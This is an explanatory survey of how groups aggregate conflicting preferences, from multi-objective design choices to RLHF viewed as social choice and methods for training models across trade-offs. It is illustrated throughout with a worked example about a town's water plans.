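Here v₁ to vₙ are a design's values on the objectives, each from 0 to 1, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. If γ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of γ penalise designs that do badly on any objective. Bergup and colleagues set γ to 0.2.

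The same formula would change the town's dispute without changing anyone's weights. With γ at 0.2 and scores out of 100, businesses give B 61.6 and A only 51.2, because A scores badly on the river. Anglers give D 70.2 and E 65.2. Residents still prefer B, so the three groups now disagree only about B and D. A group that argues about weights should therefore also check whether its members agree that the scores should be added up.

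Stakeholders at Bochum differed most in the weights they gave to economic performance, the environment and security of supply. Most put economic performance first and quality of life on campus last. One gave no weight to diverse energy sources, arguing that more technologies would need more staff. Another declined to weigh the environmental objectives. When Bergup and colleagues grouped stakeholders by how similarly they ranked the designs, the groups did not match the stakeholders' institutions. A committee with one member per institution could therefore miss some of the main disagreements.

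No design was in every stakeholder's top 10 per cent. The cheapest design ranked between 50th and 200th for each of them, and was in the top 10 per cent for only three. But every stakeholder's best designs used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre at full capacity. The stakeholders disagreed about the rest of the heating, mainly about whether to use electric heat pumps or biomass boilers. The stakeholder who cared most about investment costs favoured biomethane boilers, which are cheap to build. Two who worried about volatile energy prices wanted to use less electricity.

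The top 10 per cent is a strict test, since each stakeholder gave several designs nearly the same value. A design that just misses a stakeholder's top 10 per cent might still be acceptable to that stakeholder. Similarly, none of the town's plans is among the two favourites of all three groups, yet businesses lose little by accepting B instead of A.

The agreement on components also depends on the list of objectives. Several stakeholders said technical reliability was important, but the model could not measure it. The stakeholders were interviewed separately, and the study reports no decision by the university. It suggests a joint workshop to find compromises. The results would be useful there because they show that everyone's favourites include the geothermal plant and that people still need to discuss the boilers and heat pumps.

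Showing people hundreds of designs doesn't by itself help them choose. According to Bergup and colleagues, stakeholders helped Esser and others develop an earlier energy model of the same campus but found its large set of designs hard to interpret. In another project, Vågerö and others gave stakeholders an interactive tool for exploring energy systems that cost slightly more than the cheapest. These stakeholders, too, seemed willing to pay more to improve other objectives.

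### Choosing by target levels

*The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions* (Wierzbicki, 1979) proposed that groups could choose from a long list by stating the result they want and having a computer find the closest option. Wierzbicki argued that people making everyday decisions think about desirable levels of each objective and are seldom interested enough in their own utility functions to answer long series of questions about them.

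Each party names a reference point, which is a target level for every objective. The targets need not be achievable. For the town, where higher scores are better, we can write one of Wierzbicki's formulas as

penalty = (ρ − 1) × (sum of squared shortfalls) − (sum of squared surpluses)

where a shortfall is the amount by which a plan misses a target, a surplus is the amount by which it exceeds one, and ρ is a number above 1. The plan with the lowest penalty wins. Raising a plan's score on either objective always lowers its penalty, so a dominated plan can never win.

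Suppose the town sets ρ at 10 and the groups name these targets:

| | Target for saving | Target for river | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 80 | 40 | B |
| Residents | 70 | 60 | B |
| Anglers | 30 | 95 | D |
| Average of the three | 60 | 65 | C |

C misses each of the average targets by 10 points, so its penalty is 9 × (10² + 10²) = 1,800. B beats the saving target by 10 points but misses the river target by 20, so its penalty is 9 × 20² − 10² = 3,500. D's penalty is 7,700. The method therefore selects C, although no pair of weights would select it.

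It can select any plan on the front if the group chooses suitable targets and ρ is large enough. With ρ at 2, it would select D even if the group set the targets exactly at C's scores, because D's surplus of 30 on the river would outweigh its shortfall of 20 on saving.

The computer shows everyone the four results. Each group must then move its targets at least a fixed fraction of the way towards the joint plan, and the process repeats. If each group moves halfway towards C, the average targets become 55 for saving and 60 for the river, and C wins again. Anyone may refuse to move, which Wierzbicki calls a deadlock, and resolving it needs a separate procedure. Businesses might well refuse, since the first round has shown them that B exists. All three groups would also rather toss a coin between B and D than accept C, so they might agree to leave the procedure.

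Naming targets is easier than stating weights, but it doesn't remove the problems with weights. A point of saving counts the same in the penalty as a point of river health, so the choice of scales still sets an exchange rate between them. Wierzbicki accepts that scales affect the result but considers them a technical matter, because people who dislike the result can change their targets.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration, as it does with weights. If businesses claim to want 100 for saving and 0 for the river, the group's plan changes from C to B. If anglers respond by claiming 0 and 100, it changes back to C. Wierzbicki shows that in the simplest version of the procedure, where two parties have one objective each, the opening targets and the required fraction limit which points on the front the parties can reach.

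### Maps of the front

People name better targets if they can see what is possible. In *A framework for participatory decision support using Pareto frontier visualization, goal identification*, Efremov, Rios Insua and Lotov propose showing ordinary citizens a picture of the Pareto front and asking each to choose a point on it. With two objectives, the front is a curve on a graph. With three, their software draws a decision map, which has two objectives as its axes and a separate curve for each level of the third, like contour lines on a map. Sliders control any further objectives.

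Their example is a lake that farmers use for irrigation and residents use for recreation. The axes show farm production and the water level, and each curve shows what is possible at a given level of pollution. Along the curve for zero pollution, the last small increase in production requires letting the lake drop by about 30 per cent. Where the lake is fairly full, the curves lie close together, so even a large increase in pollution brings almost no extra production. A resident could learn both facts from the map without stating a weight. She would first choose an acceptable level of pollution, which selects a curve, then choose a point on that curve.

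Efremov and colleagues conclude from experiments, including some with university students, that the maps are simple enough "at least for people with university background". The public they want to help also includes people without that background, and people who understand a map may still disagree about which point to choose.

The method also assumes that the front has no inward curves. Where a real front curves inwards, one remedy is to fill in the gap. On a filled-in map of the town's plans, someone could choose the point halfway between B and D, but the town could achieve that point only on average, by tossing a coin between the two plans.

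Once people have chosen their points, a rule has to combine them. One proposal takes the average of the points and then looks for the option on the front that improves on it most. If the town's groups choose their favourites, A, B and E, the average is about 57 for saving and 50 for the river. The simplest measure of improvement is a weighted sum,

w₁(y₁ − g₁) + w₂(y₂ − g₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are a plan's scores and g₁ and g₂ are the averages. But g₁ and g₂ are the same for every plan, so they don't affect which plan wins. People's choices drop out, and whoever sets the weights decides. Efremov and colleagues themselves warn that this version is very sensitive to the weights.

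Wierzbicki's penalty does take the average into account. With ρ again at 10, it selects B, whereas it selected C when the groups named targets they couldn't reach. Restricting targets to points on the front also limits exaggeration, since businesses can't ask for more saving than A provides. A town that uses targets should decide in advance whether they must be achievable, because this can change the result.

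### Searching in rounds

The maps need a computed front, but a group can also guide the search while it is running. In an interactive evolutionary search, the algorithm runs for some generations and then shows people a few options. They may respond by setting targets, weights or limits on an objective, or by sorting the options into better and worse. The algorithm then concentrates on the parts of the front they seem to prefer.

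When a group is involved, the organisers have to decide whose reactions guide the search. They could combine everyone's targets into one, as Wierzbicki does, which saves computation but may find few options near anyone's own target. Or they could search near each party's target separately, which in the town would keep both B and D.

People can do the same without an algorithm. Bergup and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which McKenna and others used an energy model to design several options, discussed them with stakeholders, and revised the designs in response. This fits the options to what people want, but Bergup and colleagues object that the revisions were improvised, which makes them hard to reproduce, and that they probably left some possible options unexplored.

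### Returning a single design

Rogier Wolfert, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, thinks groups should search for a single design rather than a Pareto front. In his method, each party weights the objectives and draws a preference function for each one, showing how much they like every level of it. Software then combines these preferences and searches for the feasible design with the highest total.

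Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, argues that because only people have goals, their preferences should guide the search for a design from the start instead of being used to sort the results at the end. He also argues that a project can build only one design, and a Pareto front doesn't identify which one. Computing the whole front wastes effort on designs that nobody involved would want. The front can also exclude the best option if people prefer a middle amount of something, as Özer and Wolfert's examples showed.

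The method applies variance normalisation to each set of preference scores to make them comparable, then takes a weighted average. The single answer this gives again depends on which options are compared. If we use the town's saving and river scores as everyone's preferences and count the three groups equally, B beats D by 0.22 to 0.21. But if we add the unwanted plan that changed the winner under range normalisation (0 on saving and 30 on the river), D beats B by 0.44 to 0.35.

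A version of this problem arises during the software's search, because its pool of designs changes with every generation. Timp and colleagues handle this by repeatedly putting the best design so far back into the pool, so the software always scores it alongside the new ones. This lets the software compare old and new designs, but it doesn't determine which options a group should put in the pool.

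Wolfert writes that the method "guarantees feasible and acceptable outcomes". Software can check whether a design is feasible, but some parties may reject a design even if its group total is high.

Wolfert demonstrates the method on a marine installation and on assigning ships to jobs, and describes both examples as illustrative. Timp and colleagues' method beat Pareto-based algorithms on standard tests. They also tried it on 56 vehicle-routing problems and ten invented ship-scheduling problems modelled on real offshore work, where it consistently beat a similar weighted-sum algorithm when preferences conflicted. Wolfert is a co-author of that study, so its tests are not independent, and the researchers supplied the preferences instead of getting them from real parties. An independent trial could give one group of real parties a single recommended design and another group a Pareto front,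 then see which group reached a decision it was still willing to carry out a year later.

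## Training one AI system on people who disagree

Each party using Wolfert's software enters weights and preference functions. Developers who train a chatbot usually ask people for much less. They show a rater two answers to the same prompt and record which one the rater prefers. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjust the chatbot so it produces high-scoring answers more often. Developers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

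Raters often disagree, but the reward model gives each answer a single score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as treating disagreement as noise around a shared judgment. If raters really do hold different views, fitting the scores also determines how much weight each rater gets. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) therefore describes the loss function, the formula that training minimises, as an implicit rule for combining preferences.

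### How comparisons become scores

The usual reward model assumes that a rater's choice between answers y and z depends on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance of being picked, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 per cent chance. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

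Suppose the town's three groups are the raters, the six plans are the answers, and each group compares all 15 pairs without making mistakes.

| Plan | Businesses' wins | Residents' wins | Anglers' wins | Total wins | Learned score | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 146 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 2.6 | 171.25 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 1.8 | 157.75 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 2.3 | 175.25 |
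| E | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.3 | 161.75 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 120 |

A plan's total number of wins is its Borda count. The learned scores rank the plans in the same order as their Borda counts. Only the gaps between scores matter, so F is set to 0. B comes first, although D has the highest sum of utilities. Anglers would gain 24 points if the town built D instead of B, and residents would lose only 4, but each group's preference between the two adds one win, however strong it is.

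Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed out this link between RLHF and the Borda count in 2023, and Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any one score can't improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each plan y,

y's share of wins = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

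If we also count each plan as winning half a comparison against itself, all the plans face the same rivals. The right-hand side is then the same increasing function of r(y) for every plan, so a plan with more wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes that each answer can have any score, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that both answers in a pair come from the same pool.

The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This suits a group looking for a compromise, though critics say it rewards bland answers.

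The next step can turn a small lead into a large one. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A higher β makes training favour high scores more strongly. If the chatbot initially recommends the six plans equally often, training with β at 1 makes it recommend B about a third of the time and D about a quarter. With β at 10, it recommends B about 94 per cent of the time.

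Many developers discard even more information by keeping only the majority's choice on each pair. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the town, B wins all five of its contests and D wins four.

### Person weights that nobody chose

A real reward model must score answers that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from an answer's features rather than learning a separate score for every possible answer. If a plan's only features are its saving and its river health, and the score is a weighted sum of the two, then training the reward model sets the town's objective weights.

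Fitting such a model to the groups' 45 choices gives saving a weight of about 0.53, compared with 0.48 when the groups have equal person weights. The town would get the same 0.53 with person weights of 39 per cent each for businesses and residents and 21 per cent for anglers. Nobody proposed those person weights, and a different selection of pairs would produce different ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive the weights for the case where the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution. The learned reward is then proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over pairs of answers, where p is the probability that she picks the first answer. Training therefore puts less weight on people with stronger preferences. Someone who favours one answer by 60 to 40 in every pair has a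 weight of 0.24, while someone who favours one by 99 to 1 has a weight of about 0.01.

In their simplest example, most people slightly prefer one option and a minority strongly prefers the other. If 70 per cent of people value the first option 1 unit above the second, and the other 30 per cent value it 10 units below, average utility favours the second option by 2.3 units. But under the Bradley–Terry model the first option wins about 51 per cent of comparisons, so it gets the higher score. If the minority's loss were 1,000 units, that percentage would hardly change.

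How much we can learn about strength of preference from comparisons depends on how consistently people answer. Suppose the town compares only B and D, and a gap of 10 points in a group's totals counts as 1 in the formula. Businesses then pick B 83 per cent of the time, residents 60 per cent and anglers 8 per cent, so B wins 50.5 per cent of comparisons overall. If answers were noisier and a gap of 20 points counted as 1, the figures would be 69, 55 and 23 per cent, and D would win with 51 per cent. If everyone always picked the plan with the higher total for their group, B would win two thirds of the comparisons. More reliable raters can therefore make it harder to find the plan with the highest total utility.

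The number of labels each person supplies also matters. If an assistant chooses between each pair of plans with the probabilities that the two-feature model predicts, then on average its choices save as much and leave the river as healthy as the groups' own choices do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled feedback can therefore amount to a random dictatorship, a rule that draws one person at random, with probability equal to their share of the labels, and follows that person's wishes. This result holds in a limiting case where people always pick what they prefer, each person's share of the labels is the same on every question, and utilities are weighted sums of the features. A developer who then collects twice as many labels from businesses as from anglers gives businesses twice as much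 weight as anglers.

One advantage of a random dictatorship is that nobody gains by lying, because a person's stated preferences matter only when the draw picks that person. But it can be wasteful. All three of the town's groups would do better on average with a suitable lottery between B and D than if one group were drawn at random to choose the plan. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how a developer could choose a rule deliberately, for example by maximising total welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose.

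### Near-copies, unanimity and cycles

Standard training follows the Borda count, so it has the Borda count's weaknesses. For example, adding near-copies of an answer can change the winner. Suppose someone who wants D adds two slightly worse versions of it to the town's list. All three groups prefer D to each new version, so D gains six wins. B gains only four, because anglers prefer the new versions to B. D now leads B 16 to 15.

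Chatbots often produce near-copies because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy, proposed by Procaccia and others, that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer. Answers in a crowded region get low weights, so adding another paraphrase changes little. But developers have to decide which answers count as close, and the guarantee depends on that decision.

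A second weakness appears only when the reward model calculates scores from features. Ge and others proved in 2024 that training can then produce a model that ranks one answer above another that every rater prefers. Their theorem covers reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of features and are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or one of many other losses. The failure occurs because one set of feature weights must fit every comparison. If most of the comparisons favor one set of weights, the best overall fit may misrank a pair on which all the raters agree. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to more flexible reward models and showed that reweighting the comparisons can prevent the failure when scores are weighted sums.

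Cycles cause a different problem. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. To match these figures, x's score must be log 2 (about 0.69) higher than y's, y's must be that much higher than z's, and z's must be that much higher than x's. But the three gaps must add up to zero, because the cycle ends at the score where it began, so no reward model can match all three figures.

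*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that giving the reward model more features can make this worse. A model with few features can't distinguish some answers, so it gives them equal scores. Extra features let it separate those answers, but they also expose cycles in the preferences that no set of scores can fit. The model's total error is the sum of the errors from these two sources. In tests on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Even with unlimited data, a more detailed reward model can therefore be a worse fit to the preferences of people who disagree.

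### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measured how much average utility a training method can lose in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). In their model, each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and a person picks answer y over answer z with probability σ(η × (utility of y − utility of z)). People pick the answer they prefer more reliably when η is higher. A method's distortion is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons.

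According to Halpern and colleagues' summary of the results, RLHF without the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its original behaviour has a worst-case distortion of at least about η when η is large, and at most a constant multiple of η². No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

A small example with η = 10 shows where a factor of η/2 can come from. About 95.2 per cent of people value answer y at 0.01 and answer z at 0, while the other 4.8 per cent value z at 1 and y at 0. The majority barely cares, so its members pick y only 52.5 per cent of the time, while the minority almost always picks z. The two answers therefore tie across the whole group, even though z's average utility is five times y's. Breaking the tie at random would select z half the time, but almost never if z were one of a hundred tied answers.

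Nash learning from human feedback achieves the η/2 guarantee. Without using scores, it trains a chatbot to maximize how often people prefer its answers to those of its toughest rival. When three voters' preferences form a cycle, the chatbot gives each of the three answers a third of the time. In the town, however, B wins every majority contest, so Nash learning would always choose it. The guarantee limits how bad the worst case can be, but it doesn't recover the strength of the anglers' preference.

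That would take more information from each person. If y and z each win half of all comparisons, people may all be indifferent, or half of them may badly want y and the other half z. These cases look the same when each person makes only one comparison, but a second comparison helps distinguish them, because someone who badly wants y will pick it both times. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the population, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people it contains and then maximise any measure of welfare. How long someone takes to choose may also indicate how much they care.

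Aouad and colleagues use only single comparisons and change the loss function. Their sign estimator counts how many recorded choices the reward model gets wrong, ignoring the size of the gap between scores. They prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average. Under symmetry, two answers with the same average utility each win half the time, and increasing one answer's average raises its share of wins above half, so a majority always prefers the answer with the higher average.

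The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played each one using a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 questions, and gave its probability of preferring one answer to another on 43,834 pairs. The researchers treated the average of the 200 fitted utility functions as the truth. The direction of the reward learned by standard training was 63 degrees away from that average, and the sign estimator reduced the angle to 41 degrees. The share of pairs the reward model misranked fell from about 12 per cent to 8 per cent.

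The simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. But the simulated people differed little, with two of them typically about 10 percentage points apart on a pair. The example with a strongly opposed minority departs much further from the assumption, and there the sign estimator makes the same mistake as standard training. It would also choose B over D in the town. The method is close to majority voting, so it works best where majorities and averages already agree.

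### Voting on policies

An AI system that makes a series of decisions needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Developers can infer a person's reward function from what the person does, but this doesn't determine the function's zero or unit. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia therefore conclude in *Policy Aggregation* (2024) that adding up different people's rewards learned this way is unsound. The town had the same problem when halving the anglers' numbers moved the lead from D to B.

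Another approach is to vote on policies. Since there are infinitely many policies, nobody can list and rank them all, so the method uses volume to measure each person's ranking. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates say how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and a person's expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies she likes no better. Rescaling her rewards doesn't change this share.

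Developers can then apply ordinary voting rules. The Borda rule chooses the policy with the highest sum of these shares. The max-quantile rule makes the lowest share as high as possible, and Alamdari and colleagues prove that it can always give everyone a share of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The proof uses the policy at the shape's centre of mass. Any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so everyone likes that policy at least as much as about 37 per cent of the alternatives. The rule can usually do much better, since the central policy is chosen without considering what people want. With only the town's six plans, the max-quantile rule gives a tie between B, C and D, each of which beats at least two of the other five plans in every group's ranking.

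In their experiments, an inspector monitored five simulated warehouses but could visit only one at a time. Each person cared about accidents at certain warehouses, and the researchers drew the scale of each person's penalties at random. One test had five people who each cared about a different warehouse, and the other had ten people who each cared about a random set of warehouses. The table rescales each person's results so that the worst policy for that person scores 0 and the best scores 1. The Gini index measures inequality, where 0 means everyone does equally well. The geometric mean is higher when people do well and no one does much worse than the others.

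| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Adding up rewards did badly because it gave one person almost no weight. That is a clear failure when the reward scales are arbitrary, as they were in this experiment. But if one person's penalties are larger because she has more to lose, a rule that discards scale also discards information about her stakes. Alamdari and colleagues compared the voting rules only with rules that use raw rewards. A comparison with the sum of rescaled rewards, which is relative utilitarianism, would have been a harder test.

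Volume also has a drawback, since it counts every possible policy, including many that nobody would consider. Adding a pointless action to the inspector's options would change the shape and might change the winner, much as adding plan G did under range normalisation. The voting rules took less than ten minutes with 243 situations and ten people, but Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people or situations will need better algorithms.

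### Written rules and public input

Developers can also train a system on written rules instead of raters' choices between answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, the rules form a short "constitution". Collective Constitutional AI (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) draws the rules from public input. OpenAI has run a "Democratic inputs to AI" programme, and Meta has held a public forum on generative AI.

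Written rules are easier to inspect than a reward model, and people can object to a rule they dislike. Halpern and colleagues argue, however, that written rules move the aggregation problem up a level. Someone has to combine the public's views into one list of principles, and someone must use discretion when two principles conflict. Everyone in the town might endorse both "keep bills low" and "protect the river", yet those principles don't determine whether to build B or D. A rule that settled the choice, such as "give up a point of saving only for at least one point of river health", would bring back the dispute about weights.

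### Whether to aggregate preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a single powerful AI system that satisfies everyone's combined preferences is a poor goal. They think society should instead align many AI systems with norms suited to their roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms.

One of their arguments is that when a developer asks which answer is more helpful or less harmful, raters judge the answers against a standard rather than saying what would be best for themselves. Adding up their choices therefore doesn't measure anyone's welfare. This weakens the claim that RLHF maximises people's utility, but it also partly supports the usual method of averaging raters' choices. If raters all apply the same standard, some of their disagreement is error, and averaging is a sensible way to reduce it. Averaging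 is harder to justify when they disagree about what the standard means.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that preferences can be added into a total. People's preferences change over time and depend on the preferences and norms of the people around them, and there may be no rate at which some values can be traded against others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, who respects people's values, admits when a choice is hard, and may refuse to harm others. If a majority wants to exclude a minority, adding up everyone's preferences could produce an unjust result.

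Supporters of aggregation can appeal to Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that an AI system that meets its assumptions is maximising some weighted sum of people's utilities, even if its designers describe it differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a rational system need not rank all its options by expected utility. It could have consistent preferences within one task without having a single utility function for everything. The theorem would then not apply to the system as a whole, although it could still apply within a task that involves several people.

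Negotiation doesn't remove the question of person weights either. In Baucells and Sarin's method, people who refused to yield ended up with more influence, and the same could happen in talks about norms. Still, people may find it easier to agree on a norm than on a weight. The town's three groups could agree that an AI adviser should show them every plan on the front, state what they would lose under each, and not push its own favourite. That works as long as the council makes the final choice. If the system runs the waterworks itself, it will have to trade saving against river health every day, and the norm for advisers doesn't set the rate for that trade.

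## Training AI systems that cover a range of trade-offs

Developers can train a set of models, or one adjustable model, to cover the Pareto front between several objectives, so that someone can choose the weights after training. The usual objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a full answer would help the person asking to hurt someone.

Each objective has its own reward model, which scores every answer. The most direct method is to pick weights, train a chatbot to maximise the weighted sum of the scores, and repeat with other weights. Covering two objectives this way took eleven training runs and about 102 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026). Each additional set of weights requires another training run and another copy of the model.

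### Averaging separately trained models

Rewarded soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one training run per objective. Developers copy a pre-trained model and train each copy on a different objective. They then average the copies' parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, in proportion to the weights someone wants:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

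Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two copies. Suppose one parameter is 0.2 in the helpful copy and 0.6 in the harmless copy. With a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness, the merged model uses 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, and every other parameter is averaged in the same way. Merging takes no further training, so a user can ask for a new setting at any time.

But the merged model may not be the best one for those weights. If developers picked one of the two copies at random for each question, the average scores would lie exactly between the copies' scores. Averaging the parameters can do better or worse, because the merged model may write answers that neither copy would. Bone Soups, a later version, trains each copy on a mixture of the rewards and corrects for the mixtures when merging. Multi-objective decoding keeps the copies separate and averages their predictions for each next word,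 so it has to run all of them at once.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how close merging comes to direct training. They trained models with weights on helpfulness of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, merged neighbouring models to get the settings in between, and compared the merged models with models trained directly at those settings. On average, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by 1.11 points on the helpfulness score and 1.18 on the harm score. Using the nearest trained model instead of merging gave differences of 1.06 and 2.32. Rewarded soups merges models from opposite ends of the front, which is harder than merging neighbours, so its errors could be larger.

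### Giving one model the weights

A single model can also take the weights as part of its input. In Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, each prompt starts with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the system draws a pair of weights at random, writes them into the prompt, generates an answer and scores it on each objective. The reward is the sum of these scores, weighted as the prompt specifies, so the model learns to follow the instruction.

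The result depends on which weights the model is trained on. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on near-equal weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore tests a few weights before each round of training and trains more on those with the lowest scores. But a low score doesn't always mean that the model has more to learn. The best possible total in the town is 57.5 when the weights are equal, but at least 90 when all the weight is on one objective, so even a planner that always chose the best plan would keep being given extra training on equal weights.

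Lee and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. When they asked which animals one could hunt for fun, the model listed some when set to 100 per cent helpful, added advice about licences and local laws at 50 per cent, and refused to answer when set to 100 per cent harmless. On most tasks, the model matched or beat those trained separately for each setting. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, against 18.53 for rewarded soups. Most of the reduction comes from needing fewer runs, since each of the eleven separate runs took about 9.3 hours.

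But the effect of a 50 per cent setting depends on the scale of the reward models' scores. The weighted sum uses the raw scores, so if the harmlessness model's scores were twice as large, training at 50 per cent would have the same effect as training at 67 per cent does now. The town has the same problem when its scales are redrawn, but a chatbot's users can't see the scales.

*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) avoids putting numbers in the prompt, because language models often handle them poorly. The method uses a library of utility functions, each with a label that the model learns to associate with a style of answer. A user can rate a few sample answers, and the system picks the function that best fits the ratings. The functions can be curved, so unlike a fixed pair of weights, they can represent someone who cares little about helpfulness until an answer is reasonably safe.

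### Measuring how much a set of models covers

Researchers usually compare whole fronts by hypervolume, the size of the region of objective space that a set of options dominates, measured from a reference point that represents a poor result. With two objectives, it is an area. If the town's reference point is 0 for saving and 0 for the river, plan B dominates a rectangle 70 wide and 45 high, with an area of 3,150. The plans' rectangles overlap, so we can cut the combined region into strips and add their areas to avoid counting the overlap twice.

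| Range of saving | Best river score with at least that saving | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 95 (E) | 950 |
| 10 to 30 | 85 (D) | 1,700 |
| 30 to 50 | 55 (C) | 1,100 |
| 50 to 70 | 45 (B) | 900 |
| 70 to 90 | 10 (A) | 200 |
| Total | | 4,850 |

F adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside B's. C adds 200, even though no weighted sum would select it.

A search can maximise hypervolume by starting with the best single option and repeatedly adding the one that enlarges the area most. In the town example, the search would choose B and then D, bringing the area to 4,350, about 90 per cent of the total. The three groups' favourites, A, B and E, cover only 3,850. Hypervolume therefore measures how well a set covers the objectives, which can differ from how well it suits the people choosing from it.

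Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. If the town measured from F, its present arrangement, only B and C would count, because every other plan is worse than F on one objective. *APEX* (2026), a study of image generators, uses the original model's scores as the reference point in its main comparison and scores only one finished model per method. Its hypervolume therefore measures how much each method improved the model rather than how many trade-offs the method covers.

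### Recent training methods

MAESTRO and the two methods below don't train models to maximise hypervolume. Their developers use it to score the results.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that training on a weighted sum can get stuck when a gain on one objective cancels a loss on another. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, temporarily reduces the penalty for the loss. Suppose that a choice of words is 1 point better than expected for helpfulness and 1.5 points worse for harmlessness. With equal weights, the sum is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, so ordinary training discourages it. The new method first multiplies the loss by

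2 / (1 + e^(S/τ))

where S is the weighted gain on the other objectives, here 1, and τ controls how quickly the penalty shrinks. If τ is 1, the factor is 0.54 and the sum becomes about +0.1, so training encourages the same words.

Tan and colleagues describe this as a majority of objectives temporarily overriding a minority. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the full penalty returns as training settles. But with only two objectives, the "majority" is just the other objective. At τ = 0.05, which gave the best average in their test, the example's loss in harmlessness would count for almost nothing.

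They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on a public dataset of conversations. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then rated the answers. These are the results with equal weights:

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| Gradient-adaptive training | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
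| Rewarded soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |

Gradient-adaptive training searches for changes that improve every objective at once. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt and trains the model on answers that received those scores. In a comparison using two objectives, a model trained on only one of them averaged 7.13, better than every other method except Pareto-Lenient Consensus. On a second dataset, Pareto-Lenient Consensus had a hypervolume about 32 per cent higher than Rewards-in-Context. Pareto-Lenient Consensus doesn't help anyone choose the weights, since developers must set them before each training run.

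In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues change the training data instead. They score every example in a dataset on each objective and sort the examples into layers, as NSGA-II does with its options. They keep the top layers and, for each pair of weights, train a model on just 100 examples from those layers. A second round adds 50 examples from the new models' answers.

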